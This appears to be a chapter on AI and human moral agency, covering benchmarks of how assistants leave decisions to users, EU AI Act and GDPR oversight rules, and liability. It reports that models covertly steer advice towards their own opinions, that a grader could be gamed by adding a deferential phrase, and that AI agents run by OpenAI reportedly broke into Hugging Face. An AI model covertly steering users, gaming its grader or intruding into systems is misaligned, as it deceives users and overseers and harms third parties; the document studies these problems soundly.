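### Assistants that leave the judging to the user

When a woman asks a chatbot whether to quit her job, no manager has designed the process for her, so her protection depends mostly on how the developer trained the model. Some developers publish the values they train towards. Buijsman and colleagues describe Anthropic's constitutional method as aiming at widely shared values such as care and respect. But respect alone doesn't determine whether the model should answer her immediately, ask what she thinks, or tell her that the decision is hers, so researchers have begun to test what models do.

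Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, gave 25 models 3,000 requests that other AI models had written in the role of users. They tested six behaviours:

- asking about missing information
- avoiding manipulation of the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- keeping social boundaries, for instance by declining to be someone's boyfriend

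An AI model scored each reply by starting from ten points and deducting some for particular faults. For example, a reply lost seven points if it gave the answer when a student had asked for guidance without it.

Support for agency was generally low to moderate and varied a good deal between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. In that test, users cared about something odd, such as palindromes, and had to weigh it against an ordinary benefit, such as money. A model lost points if it steered them towards the ordinary benefit. These models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the finding that a developer's models can do well on one behaviour and badly on another.

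Sturgeon and colleagues define agency as the capacity to shape one's own future by acting in the world, which leaves out answering to other people. A model could get full marks for letting a man decide what to do about a quarrel with his sister, without ever mentioning how the quarrel looked to her. The flattery experiments suggest that this omission matters. A test of moral agency would need to include, as a seventh behaviour, bringing up the people the user's decision affects.

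In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) report a much larger test that covers well-being more broadly. They ran 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations with ten leading models. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. An AI judge scored the conversations, and human experts agreed with it in about five out of six of the cases they reviewed. Six turns can reveal behaviour that a single reply would not, but because the users are simulated, the test can't measure whether people's own judgement improves or declines.

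Models can also influence a decision while appearing to leave it open. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) made six models choose a side on questions with no correct answer, such as whether an employee should report a colleague's mistake. It then measured how much each model's choice affected its advice to users who were already leaning one way, and it reports that models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions. Users can't allow for a bias they don't know about, so developers could at least train models to disclose which side they favour.

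Ordinary training may not fix these problems. Developers often use a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will like, to decide which replies to reinforce. Sharma and colleagues tested one and found that it neither strongly favoured disempowering replies nor reliably discouraged them. They warn that training on users' immediate satisfaction may not be enough. They also noticed that their AI grader sometimes treated two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". Training a model to satisfy such a grader might teach it to add the phrase without changing its advice.

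Developers can also train AI systems directly to support users' autonomy. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) describes a method that generates several replies and picks the one with the highest score. The score rises with helpfulness and support for autonomy, and falls with dependency and coercion. On the paper's own benchmark, the method scored 0.25 higher than training on example replies and 0.07 higher than preference training, while its replies stayed about as supportive. So developers need not give up kindness to support autonomy. But the second gain is small, and researchers would need to observe people's later conduct to learn whether they had become more independent.

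### People who would rather not be slowed down

Nearly all these designs slow something down, and people generally prefer speed. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that an experienced user may want a model's best guess instead of a clarifying question. Users in Sharma and colleagues' study gave above-average ratings to many of the conversations that put their judgement at risk. A company whose assistant keeps asking people what they think could therefore lose users to a competitor whose assistant just answers. A more principled objection is that it can be disrespectful to make an adult reflect when she has asked for an answer.

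The preference for agreement may be weaker than these ratings suggest. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people in the US and UK and showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. Suppose a father who puts his family first is wondering whether to take a promotion. One adviser tells him to turn it down and spend the time with his children. Another also tells him to turn it down, but so that he stays free for a bigger offer later. The third appeals to his love for his family but tells him to take the job, since the money will help him care for them.

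Participants most often wanted to ask the third kind of adviser, which shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched both their reasons and decision and 29% for the one that matched only their decision. This suggests that people may welcome a challenge if it starts from something they care about. However, Park and colleagues inferred each person's "decision" from a questionnaire about values and didn't ask what they would do, so some participants may have chosen the third adviser because they agreed with it. The study also didn't measure whether the advice made people reconsider.

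Participants were more protective of their own role when the AI would do more. In new situations, they chose to have no adviser 12% of the time when it would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message, and 38% when it would act for them. People with stronger values were especially likely to refuse help with consulting and drafting. So at least some people already want to keep certain decisions for themselves, and designers can make that easy.

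A better reply to the objection is that the right design depends on who bears the consequences of a hasty decision. If a woman wants a chatbot to choose her holiday, a bad choice mostly affects her, so the developer should let her have a quick answer. It could also offer an optional setting that asks for her view first, for decisions she wants to practise. When a benefits official decides hastily, the claimant bears the consequences. The agency can therefore reasonably make the official decide before she sees the software's result, even if she finds it tedious, just as a hospital makes surgeons count their instruments.

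That doesn't justify every interruption. An official who has to tick a box to confirm she has considered the claimant's circumstances will soon tick it without reading. A phone call is harder to get through without thinking, because the claimant may say something unexpected. The agency should keep only the steps that sometimes change a decision, so that officials can spend their time on the claimants who need it.

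## What laws and official rules protect and leave out

Hardly any laws mention moral agency, but they can protect it by requiring practices that institutions might otherwise drop. For example, a benefits agency whose officials phone claimants before refusing them could stop the calls to save money, unless a law required them. Laws can require someone to answer for a decision, employers to keep their staff able to judge cases, or institutions to respond to the people they affect. European law does a fair amount to make someone answerable, some to make institutions respond, and very little to maintain people's skill.

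### The EU AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that assess people for public benefits, jobs or credit. Others are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

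| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording from 27 July 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Oversight and impact assessment for Annex III systems (Articles 14, 26 and 27) | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight for AI in regulated products (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

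Private companies may have even longer to comply. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system before December 2027 doesn't have to meet the high-risk rules until the system's design changes significantly, and the supplier can keep selling copies of the unchanged model. This gives both a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even if its users can't easily see when it is wrong.

Robert Austin might not have benefited from these rules even if he had lived in the EU. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Texas eligibility software works like that, so it would probably fall outside the Act, although a wrongly refused claimant needs an answer just as much whether or not the software counts as AI.

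### What the Act requires of overseers

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that build high-risk systems, to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities.

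Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

These rules are useful, and something like Article 14 would have helped Australia's aged-care assessors, who had no power to override their tool. But the two articles clearly cover only authority and competence among the five things an overseer needs in order to answer for a decision. They cover information in part, since the overseer must understand the system but need not learn how her past decisions turned out. Neither article mentions time or contact with the people affected. An agency that gave one official 400 files a day could argue that it had complied, especially since Article 26 leaves deployers free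 to organise their own resources.

"Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time to read a file. The amendment requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, where the Commission could say so and specify what counts as proof of competence. The article requires overseers to *have* the necessary competence, so a caseworker who was good at her job five years ago but has hardly decided a case since may no longer qualify. This requirement is probably the closest the Act comes to protecting moral skill, though only as a means of making the system safe.

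Child welfare staff in Allegheny County corrected many of their tool's errors, so *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far in saying there is no evidence that oversight works. But in a European Commission experiment, warning people about a biased system didn't stop it from influencing them, so making overseers aware of automation bias won't achieve much by itself.

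### Why AI literacy is not moral skill

Until July 2026, Article 4 of the EU AI Act required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They now have to take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. According to the amendment's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. In *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the law firm White & Case tells businesses that they now face less risk if an individual lacks the necessary literacy.

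The change probably matters less for moral agency than it seems to, because Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems and AI literacy is different from moral skill. The Act defines AI literacy as the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks. A caseworker doesn't need to know how a language model works to notice that a claimant is frightened of her partner, and one who does know could still miss it.

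The amendment shows how hard it would be to pass a stronger duty. If lawmakers thought it too burdensome to ensure that staff understood the software, they are unlikely to support a duty to keep staff practised at moral judgement.

### Impact assessments and explanations

Under Article 27, a public body must assess how an Annex III system will affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The same goes for private companies that provide public services, and for those that use AI to score people's credit or price their life or health insurance. Systems that manage critical infrastructure are exempt. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The organisation then sends the results to the authority that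 supervises it.

Under Article 27, an agency with one reviewer for 400 decisions a day would have to describe that arrangement, or leave it out and risk the authority noticing. But the article sets no standard for a complaints process, so the agency could satisfy the wording with a web form whose messages go to someone who can't change anything. It also doesn't have to consult claimants or consider how the system will affect its caseworkers' judgement.

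A supervisory authority can't notice problems until it has been set up. In *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), FPF, a think tank on privacy and technology, reports that only a few EU member states had formally told the Commission which body would be the main contact for supervision under the Act. Member states should have had their authorities in place by August 2025.

A claimant who has been refused can use Article 86, which gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an Annex III system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must allow people to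 challenge decisions effectively.

Article 86 of the AI Act would have given someone in Austin's position more than he got by telephone, provided that the software counted as AI. But an explanation is only the first kind of answer he needed. The article gives him no right to have the decision changed, and it doesn't require a person to explain it, so an agency could send an automatic letter. Other laws may allow him to appeal, but then the appeal, rather than the AI Act, would make someone reconsider his case.

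The right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that publishes the Act. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a deployer could argue that it has no high-risk systems to explain.

### Who counts as vulnerable

The AI Act mostly uses the word "vulnerability" in a sense that Vallor and Vierkant would find too narrow. Article 5 bans AI systems that seriously harm people by exploiting vulnerabilities due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Article 9 requires providers to consider whether a high-risk system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. In the cybersecurity rules, the word means weaknesses in the software.

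These rules protect people who are especially easy to harm. The vulnerability gap concerns a relationship, so it can also affect people who belong to no vulnerable group. A wealthy, healthy 40-year-old can fall into it if an automated system refuses her a mortgage and nobody at the bank can discuss the decision with her. An official who might be ashamed of a bad decision is vulnerable in the way the theory requires, but the Act has no reason to count that as a vulnerability.

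Article 7 of the EU AI Act at least treats vulnerability as something between two parties. When the Commission considers adding a new use of AI to the high-risk list, it must assess whether people are in a vulnerable position in relation to the deployer, for instance because the deployer has more power or knowledge. But this assessment helps the Commission decide which systems need regulation, and doesn't require the deployer to listen to those people.

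### The right to human intervention under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies whether or not the software counts as AI. It doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision.

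In the first two cases, the person can contest the decision, give her point of view and demand that a human intervene. These rights come closer to answerability than anything in the AI Act. When a law authorises the decision, that law must contain its own suitable safeguards, so a benefits claimant's protection depends largely on her country's legislature.

The word "solely" leaves the loophole that Ben Green found in many oversight policies. If a lender's software refuses an applicant and an employee glances at the screen and clicks "confirm", the lender may say that the decision wasn't solely automated. The applicant could then lose access to a reviewer who might help her, even though the employee did almost nothing. Data protection authorities say that token involvement doesn't count, and that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about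 the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Both responses help, but the applicant still has to find out how long the employee spent on her file.

The GDPR also entitles people to information about automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, describes an opinion by one of the court's advisers that this includes the reasons for a particular result. The court took a broadly similar view in 2025. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it mainly helps people when a human took part in the decision.

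The Commission has proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. According to White & Case, negotiations on the GDPR changes were continuing in July 2026. If this change passes, companies will find it easier to remove people from decisions, although applicants would keep the right to ask for a person to intervene afterwards.

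### The Council of Europe and UNESCO

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI that covers remedies as well as design. Governments that join must give people enough information to contest decisions that significantly affect their human rights, and an effective way to complain. They must also respect human dignity and individual autonomy.

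The treaty is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU, which is not a member of the Council, has declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, so the treaty will probably add little to the rules these companies already have to follow.

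UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which 193 countries adopted in 2021, says more about responsibility than either text but is not legally binding. It states that "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability", and that people should not, as a rule, hand life-and-death decisions to AI. It also says governments should always be able to attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity. A company is a legal entity, so a government could follow this advice fully and still leave an injured person with no individual to talk to.

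### Decisions that only a person may make

Some legislatures have gone further and reserved certain decisions for people. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that judgment, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

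A law can require a doctor to make a decision without ensuring that the doctor thinks about it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. California's law is better than a rule that requires only a signature because it lists what the doctor must consider. Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so an inspector could detect some violations by checking the time stamps. Arizona has passed a similar law that also requires the insurer's medical director to exercise independent medical judgement, which is closer to what patients need but harder to check.

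Germany's general law on administrative procedure sets a different limit. An authority may fully automate a decision only if legislation allows it and the decision involves no discretion or evaluative judgement. For example, a machine can apply a fixed fee, but an official must decide whether someone deserves an exception. This fits the argument from moral skill well because it leaves people the decisions that require judgement.

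But even when the rule leaves no room for discretion, a decision can be wrong because the facts are wrong or incomplete. German law also requires an authority that automates decisions to consider relevant facts a person reports that the automated process would miss. If a claimant writes that her partner controls her money, the agency can't ignore this just because its form has no box for it, so in practice someone has to read what she wrote.

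Reserving decisions for people leads to more mistakes if the machine is more accurate. California limits this risk by reserving only decisions to refuse, delay or change care. An insurer can still use software to approve treatment immediately.

### What liability can and cannot do

A court can make a company pay for harm without settling the philosophical dispute about responsibility gaps. A new EU directive on defective products treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume part of the case in the injured person's favour. A victim can therefore still be compensated even if, as Matthias worries, nobody could have predicted what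 a learning machine would do.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so a family that went without benefits because of a software error would have to seek compensation under other laws. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help people sue over harm from AI when somebody was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

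Compensation also does little to make anyone in particular answer for the harm. An insurer may pay it, and a settlement may include no admission of fault. Fear of being sued can even stop people from answering for harm, because lawyers tell their clients not to apologise. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by providing that an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence, as the Compensation Act 2006 does in England and Wales.

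Lawsuits can supplement official rules. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards". The court has not yet ruled on the allegation.

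The allegation concerns what OpenAI did before the break-in. To win, the state probably won't have to show that someone at the company controlled each of the agents' actions. Its argument is similar to Himmelreich's view that a commander is responsible for the risk she takes by sending out a drone. If the case goes ahead, lawyers will be able to demand documents and question employees under oath about who approved the safeguards. Few people harmed by an AI system could get this evidence by complaining.

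But OpenAI would be answering to a state and a judge, perhaps years after the event. The company might also settle before anyone has to explain much. California has the resources to sue one of the world's largest AI companies over a prominent incident, whereas Robert Austin couldn't get an explanation by phone. Liability therefore works better for a few serious harms than for thousands of small ones, each of which may matter a great deal to one family.

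### Whether the law should require more

If a law required every organisation that uses AI to preserve human moral agency, critics could object that nobody would know what it meant. One inspector might approve of an office where staff discuss hard cases once a week, while another might insist that staff decide every case themselves. The law could also be paternalistic, since adults are normally free to let their skills fade, and many people would dislike the state checking their moral fitness. And it would cost money that a benefits agency could otherwise spend on claimants.

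The first objection holds for a duty worded this generally. Courts enforce vague standards such as reasonable care, but they have had a long time to work out what those standards mean. It would be better to name preserving moral agency as one of a law's aims and to enforce narrower duties that an inspector can check. Three such duties seem practical enough to try.

A law on AI should require organisations to name a senior manager for each system that makes or recommends serious decisions about people. That manager would answer for the system and have the power to change it or switch it off. British banks have had a similar rule since 2016. They must assign particular responsibilities to named senior managers, and regulators can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and many of them lost access to their accounts. In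 2023, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 over his part in managing the project. He was senior enough to have made a difference, so he was much less like a moral crumple zone (a person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent) than a junior reviewer would be. But he answered to the regulator rather than to the customers. A law on AI should also give people who are seriously harmed a way to reach the named manager's office, with a deadline for a reply.

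**Skill checks.** US pilots may not carry passengers unless they have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. A law could similarly require overseers to decide a minimum number of cases without AI. An inspector could then test whether they catch planted mistakes.

These tests need a fair number of files. If an official catches 30 of 40 mistakes, her score is 75%, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%. If five officials together catch 150 of 200, the range for the office narrows to roughly 69% to 80%. So regulators should judge the office rather than punish individuals for a bad score. Officials would then also be less likely to hide their uncertainty.

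Organisations would record how often staff changed the machine's decisions and how often those changes proved right. The first figure alone isn't enough. Suppose two offices each review 10,000 refusals proposed by the same software, and staff overturn 500 in one office and 100 in the other. An independent panel then checks a sample of the refusals that stood, and finds that 1% were wrong in the first office and 4% in the second. That suggests about 95 wrongful refusals in the first office and nearly 400 in the second, so the second office needs to change how it works. A legal minimum for overturned decisions would be a mistake, because staff would meet it by overturning correct refusals.

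EU countries may be able to adopt some of these duties without waiting for another amendment. The Act allows national laws that protect workers better when their employers use AI (Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, 2026). A right to regular practice might qualify, though employers could argue that it concerns the quality of decisions more than workers' rights.

The charge of paternalism also loses much of its force here, because these duties would apply only to organisations that make decisions about other people. Officials would have to stay in practice, much as pilots do.

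The objection about cost is harder to answer in general. In the earlier example of a redesigned benefits process, the extra staff cost about $2.70 per application, which seems reasonable for decisions that can leave a family without food but would be wasteful for a system that sorts spam. A legislature could limit the duties to refusals, penalties and other decisions that seriously harm people when they are wrong, and exempt small organisations that make few of them. It could also set the duties to expire after five years unless the records showed that they had reduced wrongful decisions or helped people get an answer. Supporters would then have to produce evidence, and claimants would not have to pay indefinitely for a rule that didn't work.
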